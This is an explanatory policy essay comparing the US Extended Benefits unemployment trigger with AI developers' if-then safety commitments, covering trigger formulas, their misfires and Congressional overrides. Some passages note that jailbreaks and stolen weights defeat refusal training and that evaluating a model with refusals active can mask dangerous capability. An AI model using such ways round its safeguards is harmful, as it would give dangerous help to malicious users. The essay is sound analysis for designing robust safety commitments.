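# What state-contingent unemployment policy teaches about if-then commitments for AI risk

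## What is being compared, and what can the comparison show?

A state-contingent policy fixes in advance what will happen if a particular state of affairs arises. Unemployment insurance in the United States has contained such a rule since 1970. When unemployment in a state gets bad enough, people there who have used up their benefits can draw extra weeks of them without a new vote in Congress. Since 2023, several developers of artificial intelligence have published similar if-then promises. If one of their models turns out to be capable of something dangerous, the developer will hold it back until certain safeguards are in place. These promises have almost no history, so the unemployment rule, which has been through half a century of recessions, may seem a useful guide to them.

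### Unemployment insurance

Unemployment insurance pays people a weekly sum for a limited time after they lose a job through no fault of their own. The federal government sets broad rules, while the states run the programs and decide how much to pay. Taxes on employers' payrolls cover the cost, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Unemployment Compensation and Trade Adjustment Assistance Program* (2026). Most states replace about half of a worker's former wage up to a ceiling, which in July 2025 ranged from $235 a week in Mississippi to $1,051 in Massachusetts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Insurance* (2026). The average payment over the year to July 2026 was about $492 a week, according to the Department of Labor. The self-employed generally can't collect benefits, nor can people who quit without good cause or have no recent earnings. Only a quarter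 to a third of the unemployed draw benefits, according to Macaluso's *What Unemployment Insurance Claims Can — and Cannot — Tell Us* (2026).

Regular benefits, the first period of unemployment payments, last up to 26 weeks in most states. Sixteen states set a lower limit, and five of those stop at 12 weeks. Someone who reaches the limit without a job has exhausted their benefits, and the payments end. About 36 percent of recipients exhausted their regular benefits in the year to July 2026, according to the Department of Labor. No state met the conditions for extra weeks during that period.

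Ganong and Noel (2019), in *Consumer Spending During Unemployment*, used bank account data and found that household spending dropped sharply when unemployment benefits ran out, even though families could see the date coming. They calculate that lengthening benefits does four times as much to keep a household's spending steady as raising the weekly amount. A Department of Labor (2017) study found that, four to six years after their claims, recipients who had exhausted their benefits were less likely to have a job than those who had not, and had lost more household income. Some of that gap surely arises because people with poor job prospects are more likely to exhaust their benefits, so it is weak evidence about the effects of running out.

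In a recession more people reach the limit on benefits, for reasons that have less to do with them. In the Great Recession, which began in December 2007, the number of unemployed people rose from 7 million in 2007 to 14.8 million in 2010, and the average spell of unemployment grew much longer, according to a Department of Labor brief (2021). The usual worry about long benefits is that they let people search less hard for work. Alan Krueger and Bruce Meyer argued in 2002, in a passage that Kroft and Notowidigdo quote, that this probably does less damage in a recession than in a boom. If ten people are after one job, it matters little for total employment whether an eleventh applies. Krueger and Meyer conceded that there was little research on the point. Benefits also put money into the economy when spending is weak, which the Congressional Research Service's *The Fundamentals of Unemployment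 Compensation* (2026) lists as one of the system's two main objectives.

Not every economist accepts the case. An LSE (2015) article argued that average US benefits were about right but moved the wrong way over the business cycle, since recovery comes faster when people expect benefits to fall. Its scheme needs a government that can keep its word. According to the article, a government that can't is tempted to extend benefits and keep them high while many people are out of work.

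Congress created Extended Benefits (EB) in 1970 as a permanent program that adds 13 or 20 weeks of payments when a state's unemployment meets set conditions. The federal government and the state each pay half. Since then, Congress has also passed seven emergency extensions, which are temporary programs of extra benefits for a particular recession.

### If-then commitments

In 2023 Holden Karnofsky worked with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to develop the idea of conditional safety promises for AI companies. Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) gives the general formula: "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place." If the mitigations are not ready, the developer delays releasing or building the model until they are.

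Karnofsky discusses at length a model that could coach a malicious person through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon. A model counts as having this capability if it would give someone with a college education, no deep expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10 percent. A developer with such a model may offer it only in forms that reliably keep determined users from getting the advice. The developer must also guard the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run a copy, so well that terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot do both should not deploy or even store the model, which in practice probably means pausing development once the warning signs appear.

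Both safeguards exist because companies train models to refuse dangerous requests, but that training can fail. Users keep finding patterns of dialogue that get round the refusals (jailbreaks), and someone with the weights can undo the training altogether.

Part of the appeal of if-then commitments is political. People who expect dangerous models soon can sign the same promise as people who never expect them, because the doubters think it will require little of them beyond some testing. Similarly, a legislator can vote for an automatic unemployment rule without forecasting a recession. Karnofsky did not expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities, and treated the early ones as prototypes for regulation.

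### The six parts of a conditional commitment

An if-then commitment must specify six things: the indicator to watch, the threshold that triggers a response, who measures the indicator, what the response is, when the response ends, and who can amend the commitment. If any of these is left unspecified, the commitment can become ineffective without anyone breaking it. For example, if nobody is responsible for measuring, a model can cross the threshold without anyone having to find out.

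Federal statute and the Department of Labor's regulation, *Federal-State Unemployment Compensation Program* (2016), specify nearly all of this in detail for Extended Benefits (EB). Karnofsky's example specifies the capability and the safeguards, but not how the capability would be tested or the commitment amended. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows how one AI developer handles both.

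| Part | Extended Benefits | If-then commitment (Karnofsky's weapons example, with Anthropic's procedures) |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Share of insured workers claiming benefits, or the ordinary unemployment rate | How far the model can help a non-expert build a weapon |
| Threshold | A set rate, usually together with a rise over earlier years | A substantial chance that the non-expert succeeds |
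| Measurer | State agencies weekly; Bureau of Labor Statistics monthly | The developer's own staff, with some outside review |
| Response | 13 or 20 more weeks of payments | Safeguards on use and storage; failing that, no release or a halt |
| Switching off | When the conditions no longer hold, after at least 13 weeks | The halt ends when the safeguards are ready; the safeguards have no end date |
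| Authority to amend | Congress; states may adopt or decline easier triggers | The company's board, on a proposal from its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer |

EB and AI halts end for different reasons. EB switches off as unemployment falls. When a state no longer meets the conditions, payments stop at once, even for a person with weeks left to claim, as the Congressional Research Service notes. A model does not become less capable over time, so an AI halt ends when the developer finds that its own safeguards are now good enough. A rival can also end an AI halt, whereas no state's EB trigger depends on what a neighboring state does. Karnofsky suggested that early promises might include an escape clause, which would let a developer stop complying if a competitor outside the scheme was close to building a more capable model.

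Anthropic also has the authority to amend its policy, and did so in February 2026. Karnofsky, who joined the company full-time in January 2025, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that it had always been able to do this. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe the earlier policy as tying required safeguards to capability levels and including a commitment to pause. The current policy separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes of those recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objected that nobody has committed to pausing "if you can simply change the commitment any time".

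A promise that can be amended can still be binding, but the easier it is to amend, the less it changes what its maker would have done anyway. Congress can rewrite the Extended Benefits (EB) law whenever it has the votes, but until then the law obliges states to pay. Changing the statute ordinarily requires both chambers and the president to act in public, whereas a company needs only its own board's consent to change its commitment.

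### Limits of the analogy

The largest difference is who wants the trigger to fire. EB releases money that people want, while an AI trigger requires the company that made the promise to spend more on safeguards or keep a product off the market. The LSE economists worried that a government would pay more than its rule should allow. The corresponding worry about an AI developer is that it will do less than it promised. An override is a decision by those with authority over a rule to suspend, replace or rewrite it. Overrides would probably add weeks of benefits in unemployment policy but remove safeguards in AI. So Congress's readiness to step in when EB fell short is no reason to think that anyone will step in when an AI promise falls short.

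The states look like a closer parallel than Congress to a company weighing what its promise will cost, because they pay half the cost of EB and may decline its easier triggers. The Congressional Research Service reports that 13 states adopted an easier trigger during the pandemic but tied its end date to full federal funding.

Unemployment can also be measured more precisely than a model's ability to help someone build a weapon. State agencies compute the insured unemployment rate every week from the full record of claims, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates the total rate every month from a survey. These numbers are routine enough that in 2011 the Department of Labor changed how it calculated the second decimal place of the ratio of a state's current rate to its past rates, rounding it instead of cutting off the extra digits. Capability evaluators cannot ask novices to try to make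 and release a weapon with a model's help, so they rely on substitutes such as laboratory tasks with a harmless organism or exam questions in biology.

These can leave the answer open for a long time. Anthropic switched on stricter safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the weapons risk was low. Karnofsky wrote that more than nine months later, after a well-funded randomized trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

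Even a familiar statistic can be a poor measure of what it is supposed to track. Macaluso points out that the weekly count of people drawing unemployment benefits excludes anyone who has exhausted them, so it understates long-term unemployment most when conditions are worst. A new test of AI capability deserves at least as much suspicion as this count.

Mistakes are also easier to repair in unemployment policy than in AI risk, because a state can pay a benefit late. The pandemic programs expired in September 2021, but states still paid an estimated $0.8 billion in fiscal year 2025 for weeks of unemployment that fell within them, according to the Congressional Research Service. Late payment still does harm, since it can't undo the weeks in which a family cut its spending. Jonathan Gruber, an economist at MIT, complains in MIT's *Economists weigh a new approach to unemployment insurance* that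 Congress often decides at the last minute or after benefits have lapsed.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, or someone steals them, other people have copies that no one can recall. A model that runs only on the company's own servers is a milder case, because the company can withdraw the model, though not the advice it has already given.

The trigger for Extended Benefits (EB) uses an unemployment rate averaged over 13 weeks or three months, which delays the response. That delay is tolerable for a payment but would be reckless for the release of model weights. Karnofsky therefore describes a buffer, in which tests trigger the commitment as a model nears the dangerous capability, rather than only once it clearly has it.

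Finally, the record of unemployment benefits is far longer than that of AI safety policies. Congress created temporary programs of extra benefits nine times between 1958 and 2020, and EB has run alongside most of them. Frontier safety policies, in which developers state which capabilities or risks call for which safeguards, date from September 2023, when Anthropic published the first one. Anthropic had issued nine versions of its policy by July 2026.

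Knowledge of how such rules fail can carry over from a record like that to AI commitments. In the recession of the early 1990s, the original EB trigger did not switch on in many states, and Congress responded by allowing an alternative, according to the Department of Labor. This misfire, a trigger failing to act when it should, happened even though the rule had the force of law, good data and recipients who wanted it to work. A developer can look for the same fault in its own promise. The lesson is strongest where EB had an easier task than AI commitments do, as with measurement, and weakest where a failure came from politicians' wish to pay benefits. The number of recessions in which EB misfired depends on one American program and its particular formulas, so we can't use it to estimate how often AI commitments will fail.

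## How does the extended-benefits trigger work, and why did it switch off while unemployment was high?

Extended Benefits (EB), the permanent program that provides extra weeks of unemployment benefits, has stopped paying in states with high unemployment because of two features of its trigger formula. The first is the lookback, which requires the current unemployment rate to exceed the rate of earlier years by a set margin. Once a slump has lasted a year or two, the earlier rates are high too, so the state no longer meets the condition. The second is that the trigger's main measure of unemployment leaves out people who have moved from regular benefits to an extension, so it can fall simply because people stay out of work longer.

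### The current rules

The U.S. *Federal-State Extended Unemployment Compensation Act of 1970*, as amended, requires every state to have a trigger based on its insured unemployment rate (IUR), the share of workers covered by unemployment insurance who are currently claiming regular benefits. It also lets states adopt optional triggers that are easier to meet. One uses the IUR, and the other uses the total unemployment rate (TUR), the ordinary rate from the monthly household survey.

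In the formulas below, I is the state's average IUR over the latest 13 weeks, and I₁ and I₂ are its averages over the same weeks one and two years earlier. U is the state's average seasonally adjusted TUR over the latest three months, and U₁ and U₂ are its averages over the same months one and two years earlier.

| Trigger | Condition | Extra weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | I ≥ 5%, and I ≥ 1.2 × (I₁ + I₂) ÷ 2 | 13 |
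| IUR option | I ≥ 6% | 13 |
| TUR option | U ≥ 6.5%, and U ≥ 1.1 × U₁ or U ≥ 1.1 × U₂ | 13 |
| TUR option, upper tier | U ≥ 8%, with the same lookback | 20 |

A state needs to meet only one of the triggers in its law to pay extended benefits. The extra weeks from different triggers aren't added together, and an optional trigger can never switch off benefits that the mandatory trigger would switch on.

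A state calculates its IUR by dividing the average weekly number of people claiming regular benefits by the average number of people in covered jobs. The job figures come from the first four of the last six completed quarters, so they are all at least six months old. After a wave of layoffs, the state is still dividing by the larger number of jobs it had before, which makes the rate a little lower than current figures would.

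EB lasts at most 13 weeks, or 20 in the upper tier. Within those limits, a person can draw half as much in EB as they could in regular benefits, or 80 percent as much in the upper tier. Someone in a state that stops regular benefits at 12 weeks therefore gets six extra weeks instead of 13. Claimants must also have worked full-time for at least 20 weeks in the period used to qualify for benefits, or have earned an equivalent amount.

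Averaging over 13 weeks makes the trigger slow. Suppose a state's weekly rate jumps from 2 percent to 8 percent and stays there. The average passes 5 percent in the seventh week, and EB starts in the third week after that, ten weeks after the jump. The delay doesn't affect most people who lost their jobs in the jump, since they have 26 weeks of regular benefits to use first, but it hurts people who were already near the end of their regular benefits.

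Once EB switches on or off in a state, it stays that way for at least 13 weeks. A state that meets the conditions again a week after EB switches off must still wait until the 13 weeks are over. For many claimants, that is as long as their entire extra entitlement.

States have followed these formulas almost exactly. Acosta, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Macroeconomic Effects of UI Extensions at Short and Long Durations*, wrote a program that uses each state's unemployment figures and chosen options to calculate whether EB should be on. After they corrected errors in the federal notices, its results for 1976 to 2022 differed from what states did in 52 of 125,970 state-weeks. Across all the extension programs, the remaining mismatches typically arose because states started paying slightly too early or too late. So when EB stopped during high unemployment, it was almost always because the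 formula required it. The EB record is therefore poor evidence about whether AI developers will keep their commitments, but it is much better evidence about how a commitment can go wrong even when everyone keeps it.

### How the rules changed

The original 1970 trigger was easier to meet than today's. Congress made three lasting changes to it and, starting in October 1972, also temporarily suspended the lookback several times.

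| Act | Mandatory state trigger | Trigger options | National trigger | Claimants in the IUR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | IUR of 4%, at 120% of the two prior years | None | National IUR of 4.5% | Regular and extended |
| 1976 | Unchanged | IUR of 5%, no lookback | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| 1981 | IUR of 5%, at 120% | IUR of 6%, no lookback | Abolished | Regular only |
| 1992 (in force from March 1993) | Unchanged | Adds TUR of 6.5% or 8%, at 110% of either prior year | None | Unchanged |

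The national trigger could switch EB on in every state at once. It did so on January 1, 1972, after the national rate was 4.85, 4.85 and 4.64 percent in September, October and November, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Staff Data and Materials on Unemployment Compensation* (1974). The rate then fell below 4.5 percent, and the national trigger was off again by the end of March. It had not switched on again by April 1974, when the report was written.

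The act of 1981 made EB harder to get by abolishing the national trigger, raising both state thresholds by a percentage point and no longer counting people on extensions in the IUR. The higher thresholds took effect on September 25, 1982, according to Price's *1981 and 1982 Changes in the Unemployment Insurance Program*. Three weeks earlier, the president had signed a new emergency extension for people whose benefits were running out. *Why Extended UI Benefits were Turned Off Prematurely for Workers* (Bell, Hedin and colleagues, 2021) quotes the economist Stephen Woodbury as saying that the act's changes "very nearly disabled the program".

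The law and documents from the time indicate that the U.S. Congress changed the IUR in 1981, although Bell and colleagues date the change to 1980. In 1970 Congress had told states to count all "individuals filing claims for weeks of unemployment", but the present wording covers only people "filing claims for regular compensation". The U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 01-82* (1981), which explained the new law to state agencies that October, lists the exclusion of extension claims among the amendments in the Omnibus Budget Reconciliation Act of 1981. Price (1983) also dates the change to 1981. The 1980 date may come from a separate act that amended EB that December. After the 1981 change, most states rewrote their own laws to match the new count (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 1983).

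Congress added the TUR option because the trigger had failed in the recession of the early 1990s, but few states adopted it. Acosta and colleagues count seven states with the option at the end of 1993 and 11 in 2007, while 36 to 39 have had the IUR option at any given time since its early days. In most states, then, extra weeks of benefits still depended on the IUR.

### What the lookback does in a long slump

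Suppose a state's IUR was 4.2 percent two years ago and 4.6 percent last year, and is 5.4 percent now. Dividing 5.4 by the average of the two earlier years, 4.4, gives 1.227. The state truncates this to 122 percent, because the Department of Labor's 2011 switch to rounding applied only to the TUR. The IUR is above 5 percent and the ratio is above the required 120 percent, so EB is on.

A year later the rate is still 5.4 percent. The old 4.2 has dropped out of the comparison and last year's 5.4 has come in, so the state now has to beat the average of 4.6 and 5.4, which is 5.0 percent. The ratio is 108 percent and EB stops, although just as large a share of insured workers are claiming benefits as before. To stay on, the state would have needed a rate of 6.0 percent. (If the first two years had come in the opposite order, the ratio would be 112 percent and EB would stop all the same.)

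If unemployment jumps once and then stays level, the state passes the lookback in the first year as long as the new rate is at least 1.2 times the old one. In the second year, the new rate must be at least 1.5 times the old one, because half of the comparison period now falls within the slump. After two years, the current rate is 100 percent of the rate it is compared with, so EB stops however high unemployment is. To pass the lookback year after year, a state's rate would have to keep rising by about 13 percent annually.

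Alaska ran into this in the program's first year. It began paying EB at the end of January 1971 and had to stop at the end of November, with an IUR of 6.8 percent when the law asked for only 4. The national trigger brought the payments back from January to March 1972. When it switched off, 38 states had rates above 4 percent, and nine of those failed the lookback. The Senate Finance Committee's staff listed the nine as they stood on April 1, 1972:

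| State | IUR (%) | As percent of two prior years |
|---|---|---|
| Alaska | 14.46 | 106 |
| Washington | 11.46 | 98 |
| Rhode Island | 7.81 | 117 |
| Montana | 7.79 | 116 |
| North Dakota | 7.65 | 118 |
| Oregon | 7.07 | 96 |
| Michigan | 6.74 | 104 |
| Idaho | 6.73 | 112 |
| California | 6.65 | 99 |

Alaska would have needed a rate above 16 percent to qualify, and Washington about 14 percent. North Dakota missed by about 0.1 percentage points. But a state with a rate of 4 percent could pay extended benefits if its rate had been 3.3 percent or less in the previous two years.

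The Alaskan figure is a little less shocking than it looks, because the IUR is not seasonally adjusted and Alaska's winters put many people out of work. The state's ratio of 106 percent implies that its IUR averaged about 13.5 percent in the same weeks of 1970 and 1971, and in early March 1974 the rate was 12.7 percent. With a plain 4 percent threshold, Alaska might have paid EB every spring, even without a recession. Bell and colleagues cite work by Wenger and Walters that traces the lookback mainly to this problem. Seasonally adjusting every state's weekly claims was difficult and expensive, and comparing each week with the same week in earlier years was a cheap substitute.

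But seasons can't be the whole explanation, because the TUR is already adjusted for them and Congress gave the TUR option a lookback too. The Department of Labor says the lookback is also meant to confine EB to times when unemployment is "both high and increasing", because that is when a state's labor market is getting worse. Some states have high unemployment even in good times, and without a lookback they might pay extended benefits permanently, with the federal government covering half the cost.

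But the argument for extra weeks was that jobs are hard to find in a recession, and that depends on how high unemployment is, not on whether it is still rising. A person who exhausts their benefits in the second year of a slump faces the same shortage of jobs as someone who did so in the first. A lookback of one or two years also can't distinguish a state with chronic unemployment from a state in a long recession. The nine states of 1972 probably included both kinds. National insured unemployment had risen from 2.1 percent in 1969 to 4.1 percent in 1971, so these states were being compared with years when unemployment was already high.

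The evidence from 1974 is more mixed. On March 2 of that year, 23 states had rates of at least 4 percent, and none of them passed the lookback. (Delaware passed it, at 122 percent, but its rate was 3.96 percent.) In most of the 23, unemployment was lower than it had been in the two previous years. A defender of the lookback could fairly say that it worked as intended in those states, because it withheld benefits when a slump was ending. Whether the lookback misfired depends on what one thinks EB is for.

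Most states have since protected themselves against the worst cases. All nine rates in the table would meet the 6 percent threshold of today's IUR option, which has no lookback. The TUR option offers less protection because it does have one. Its lookback is easier to meet than the original, since the rate has to be only 10 percent higher than in one of the two earlier years, but a rate that jumps and then stays level still fails after two years.

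California switched on EB through the TUR option in March 2009, when its unemployment rate was 9.7 percent. Until the end of 2013, Congress let states compare the current rate with three earlier years instead of two, which kept EB available for longer. California still failed the lookback in May 2012, when its unemployment rate was 10.9 percent, higher than when the payments began. As a result, nearly 100,000 people stopped receiving EB.

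An AI commitment would have the same fault if it measured each new model against recent ones. For example, a developer might promise stronger safeguards whenever a model scores 20 percent above the average of the previous two on a test of dangerous skills. If every model scored 10 percent above the one before, none would trigger the safeguards, even though the tenth would score more than twice as high as the first. Karnofsky's threshold for help with weapons avoids this because it is based on a novice's chance of success, regardless of what earlier models could do.

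A lookback is also harder to justify for AI. Unemployment varies by season, and some states always have more of it than others, so the past is a reasonable guide to whether this year is unusual. But a model's usefulness to terrorists matters even if earlier models were just as useful. It does make sense to measure how much a model adds to the help a person could get without any AI, but that baseline should stay fixed rather than rise with each release.

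### The people missing from the count

The second fault takes effect faster than the lookback. If a state has 100,000 covered workers and 6,000 of them are claiming regular benefits, its IUR is 6 percent. Suppose 1,500 of those claimants then reach the end of their regular benefits and move on to EB, while no one finds or loses a job. The state may count only the remaining 4,500, so the move lowers its IUR to 4.5 percent, which switches EB off and ends the extra weeks for the 1,500 who had just started them.

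In a recession, new claims partly replace the ones that drop out. But when layoffs slow and hiring doesn't recover, fewer people start claiming, those already out of work pass the 26-week mark, and the insured unemployment rate falls much as it would in a recovery.

There is a case for leaving these people out. If states counted them, two states with identical job markets could show different rates because one paid benefits for longer, and an extension would help keep the trigger on. Longer benefits may also raise unemployment. Acosta and colleagues estimate that 13 more weeks raise a state's unemployment rate by 0.28 percentage points if people could already draw benefits for less than 60 weeks, and by almost nothing if they could draw them for longer. That effect is small compared with the gaps this fault has caused. And if Congress had wanted only to improve the measure, it would have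 had to lower the thresholds to keep the rule as strict as before, but it raised them in the same act.

By then, Congress had known of a partial remedy for a decade. In December 1971, it passed an emergency extension with a threshold of 6.5 percent, for which states added the rate at which people were exhausting regular benefits to the ordinary IUR. It returned to the idea in the emergency extension of the early 1990s, which used an "adjusted IUR" that included people who had recently exhausted their benefits. People therefore still counted for a time after their regular benefits ran out, but those who had been out of work for a very long time did not. The adjustment also applied only to the temporary program, and states still calculate the permanent EB trigger from regular claims alone.

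California failed the TUR lookback in May 2012. It could still have kept EB through its IUR option, which requires a rate of 6 percent and has no lookback, but its official IUR, which excludes people on extensions, was only 3.89 percent. Bell and colleagues recalculated the rate with those people included and got 7.56 percent. They estimated that this rate would have stayed above 6 percent until about September, giving Californians roughly four more months of EB.

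The pandemic produced the clearest cases, partly because unemployment in 2020 was so far above that of the previous two years that states generally passed the lookback test. The trigger also worked well as unemployment rose. An unusually large share of the unemployed claimed benefits, which raised the IUR, and every state except South Dakota had a period of EB that year.

Minnesota's extended benefits (EB) began in May 2020, after the state's insured unemployment rate (IUR) had gone above 5 percent. Over the autumn, the share of workers claiming unemployment benefits of any kind held fairly steady, but more and more of them were on extensions, which the official IUR doesn't count. That rate was 4.80 percent for the 13 weeks to November 28. It would have been 7.41 percent, and rising, if it had included people on EB and the pandemic's emergency extension. The Department of Labor announced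 on December 13 that EB would switch off in the state, and the payments ended on December 19, with 25,302 people claiming them in the last week.

Bell and colleagues found the same thing in 32 states and territories by March 28, 2021. Michigan, where EB was due to switch off on April 17, was the 33rd. Its TUR had fallen to 6.4 percent, only a tenth of a point below the TUR option's threshold, and its official IUR was 4.5 percent. Counting people on extensions would have raised the IUR to 10.3 percent. California's official IUR was also falling toward 5 percent that March, while about 14 percent of its workers were drawing regular or extended benefits. California kept paying EB to some 400,000 people because it had adopted the TUR option and its survey-based rate was still high enough.

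At least 314,841 people in the first 32 places had been on EB shortly before it ended. It is hard to say how much harm this did. The figure leaves out everyone who would have moved on to EB later, but many of the people who lost EB could go back to the emergency extension after Congress lengthened it at the end of December 2020 and again in March 2021. The 25,302 in Minnesota became eligible within weeks. Eligible people were not always paid promptly, though. In California, about 185,000 people ran out of benefits when the emergency programs briefly lapsed in December 2020, and they could not file for further weeks until March.

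The 33 cases also differ in how badly the trigger went wrong. In Maryland, Minnesota, Ohio and South Carolina, EB ended while the total number of people claiming benefits was not falling. In Alabama and Virginia that number was falling, and a fuller count would only have delayed the end of EB. The delay would still have mattered in Alabama, where EB was paying more than a quarter of all claimants at its peak, shortly before it stopped.

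The trigger went wrong in Minnesota because the response to it changed the number it used. The corresponding mistake with an AI model would be to test it with its safeguards already in place. A model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests will give a tester little help with a weapon, so the developer might conclude that it is harmless and needs no protection. But the refusals are part of the protection, and anyone who bypasses them with a jailbreak or stolen weights gets the abilities that the test missed. A developer can avoid this mistake by testing a version of the model that doesn't refuse.

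A faulty test would affect an AI commitment somewhat differently from how it affected EB in Minnesota. EB switches off by formula, but the safeguards in Anthropic's policy have no end date, so a fault is more likely to stop an AI commitment from ever taking effect than to end it early. Outsiders would also find the fault harder to notice. Bell and colleagues could work out the missing claimants by adding up the counts that the Department of Labor publishes for each program. Outsiders who doubt a developer's test can't remove the model's refusals and rerun the test unless the developer has released the weights.

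## Why did Congress keep overriding the trigger?

Congress overrode the trigger for Extended Benefits (EB) mostly because states with high unemployment weren't getting extra weeks of benefits, or because lawmakers in a recession wanted to provide more than EB's 13 weeks. Some overrides fixed a bad formula, while others settled disputes over spending, as in 1981, when the side that wanted to spend less won.

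### Suspending the lookback

Nine states with high unemployment failed the lookback in the spring of 1972. That October, Congress let states ignore the lookback when deciding whether to switch EB off. In July 1973 it let them ignore the lookback when switching EB on as well, provided that their rate was at least 4.5 percent. At the end of that year it lowered this minimum to the original 4 percent, and a fourth act in March 1974 extended the exemption until June.

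Each suspension lasted only a few months, and a state could use it only if its own law allowed. By the Senate Finance Committee's dates, the acts of July 1973, December 1973 and March 1974 each became law within three days of the previous suspension expiring. Congress had suspended the requirement seven times by December 1976, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Extending Unemployment Compensation Benefits During Recessions* (2014). Congress then gave states a permanent option to pay EB at an insured unemployment rate of 5 percent, with no lookback.

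This is the best example of an override that repaired a rule. The suspension treated states with the same unemployment rate alike, and Congress kept a version of the change after the slump ended. But the temporary acts went further than repairing the fault required. In March 1974 they let 23 states pay extra weeks of benefits, although unemployment had fallen in most of those states. Congress set the permanent option one percentage point higher, which suggests that it also thought 4 percent without a lookback was generous.

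### The tightening of 1981

The attempt to shrink EB began before Ronald Reagan took office. In 1979 the Carter administration proposed to stop counting people on EB in the insured unemployment rate (IUR). The Department of Labor made the change by regulation in February 1980. *Temporary Programs to Extend Unemployment Compensation* (Lake 2003) reports that the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, challenged the change in federal court. The court found it illegal because such a change needed legislation, and the department returned to the old count that December.

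The Senate Finance Committee's *Unemployment Compensation Amendments* (1980) had by then proposed exactly that, together with an end to the national trigger. Congress did both in the act of August 1981. (An AI developer that writes its own policy could redefine the capability it tests for in the same way, leaving the threshold untouched, and would not need a legislature's permission.)

When the committee made its proposal in September 1980, the national trigger was on and every state was paying EB. The federal account that covered half the cost owed the Treasury $7.6 billion, partly because it had also paid for an emergency extension in the 1970s. That earlier override had therefore added to the debt that made the committee's proposal attractive.

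Reagan's budget plan, *America's New Beginning* (1981), listed regular unemployment benefits among the safety-net programs it would protect. It instead listed EB, which was to cost $4.1 billion that year, among newer programs with "explosive growth patterns". The Heritage Foundation's *The Reagan Economic Program* defended the administration's cuts as a way to remove misdirected benefits and return such programs to their original purpose.

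This argument had some merit. A national trigger pays extended benefits (EB) even in states where jobs are easy to find, and by 1980 it had done so three times. *An Analysis of the 1981-82 Changes in the Extended Benefit Program* found that the new rules shrank EB most when unemployment was fairly modest, as a defender of the cuts would want. Most of the reduction came from changes to the trigger, and much less came from stricter rules for individual claimants. *Extended Unemployment Benefits* (Nicholson and Needels 2004) cites a simulation in which all the changes together reduced the number of people on EB by 25 to 30 percent in the early 1980s.

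But the cuts also came during the worst recession since the 1930s. They confined EB to about half the states, Lake writes, and in September 1982 Congress created an emergency extension partly to make up for them. Barely a year after narrowing a permanent program whose cost the states shared, Congress was paying for a temporary one entirely from federal funds. The 1981 act was a defensible way to direct help to the places that needed it, but Congress largely abandoned its promise to spend less in recessions during the act's first recession.

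### Adding weeks by emergency law

The table shows the maximum number of weeks added by each of the seven emergency extensions since 1970, and how many acts of Congress started, changed or prolonged each one.

| Payments began | Most extra weeks | Acts of Congress | Payments ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 13 | 2 | March 1973 |
| 1975 | 26 | 4 | January 1978 |
| 1982 | 16 | 6 | June 1985 |
| 1991 | 33 | 6 | April 1994 |
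| 2002 | 26 (more for airline workers) | 4 | March 2004 |
| 2008 | 63 | 12 | December 2013 |
| 2020 | 53 | 3 | September 2021 |

Acosta and colleagues write that every recession since 1958 has produced a program of this kind. According to the Congressional Research Service, the short recession of 1980 was an exception. The national trigger switched on EB in every state that July, so perhaps Congress created no emergency program because the automatic one was working. One case is weak evidence, though. The national trigger was also on from February 1975 to July 1977, and during that time Congress doubled the emergency weeks from 13 to 26.

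The 1991 program shows how much an emergency law depends on the politics of the moment. Congress passed a first version in August. President George H. W. Bush signed it but did not declare the budget emergency required for it to take effect, so nobody received benefits. Bush vetoed a second bill in October and signed a third in November, 16 months after the recession began. The resulting program largely replaced EB. States paid half the cost of EB, but the federal government paid for all of the emergency program, so a governor could save the state money by switching off EB and having people draw emergency benefits instead.

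In 2002 Congress offered 13 extra weeks of benefits in every state and another 13 in states with high unemployment. It identified those states using the EB trigger, with the IUR threshold lowered to 4 percent. But it kept the lookback, so the program repeated the weakness in the permanent rule that it was meant to compensate for. By January 2003 only 13 states had qualified for the second 13 weeks, fewer than people had expected when the act passed.

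The 2008 program avoided this mistake. It began with 13 weeks in all states, and by November 2009 it had four tiers worth up to 53 weeks. The later tiers depended on a state's current unemployment rate, not on its past. Together with regular benefits and EB, workers in the worst-hit states could receive up to 99 weeks.

Congress also amended EB itself. In February 2009 it took over the states' half of the cost, and in December 2010 it introduced the temporary three-year lookback. Congdon and Vroman (2021), in *Extending Unemployment Insurance Benefits in Recessions*, report that the offer of full funding led 26 states and the District of Columbia to adopt the easier optional trigger, which uses the total unemployment rate (TUR). More than two-thirds of the people who started on EB between 2008 and 2012 could do so only because of those adoptions.

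Nicholson and Needels argue that Congress kept creating temporary programs instead of fixing the permanent one mainly because of who pays. States pay for half of EB and none of an emergency extension, so they have a clear reason to prefer emergency extensions. Survey responses support this explanation. Of 25 responding states that had adopted the TUR option after 2009, 21 gave federal funding as a main reason.

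Emergency laws also have a better justification than cost-shifting. They let a legislature add benefits when it judges that a particular recession requires more. Nobody writing a formula in 1970 could have anticipated the job market of April 2010, when 45.5 percent of the unemployed had been out of work for 27 weeks or more. Even a perfectly reliable EB trigger would have given them only 13 or 20 additional weeks of benefits.

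### Dates instead of conditions

During the pandemic, Congress stopped tying emergency weeks of benefits to state unemployment rates. In March 2020, it gave everyone who had exhausted regular benefits 13 more weeks. It raised this to 24 weeks in December and to 53 in March 2021, and set a single end date in early September 2021.

A uniform rule made sense in the spring of 2020 because businesses were closing in every state at once, and state agencies with old computer systems were struggling to process the claims they already had. By March 2021 the case for a uniform rule was weaker, since states were recovering at different speeds. A fixed end date was easy to administer, but it required Congress to guess how many people would still need help in September, and a trigger was supposed to make that guess unnecessary.

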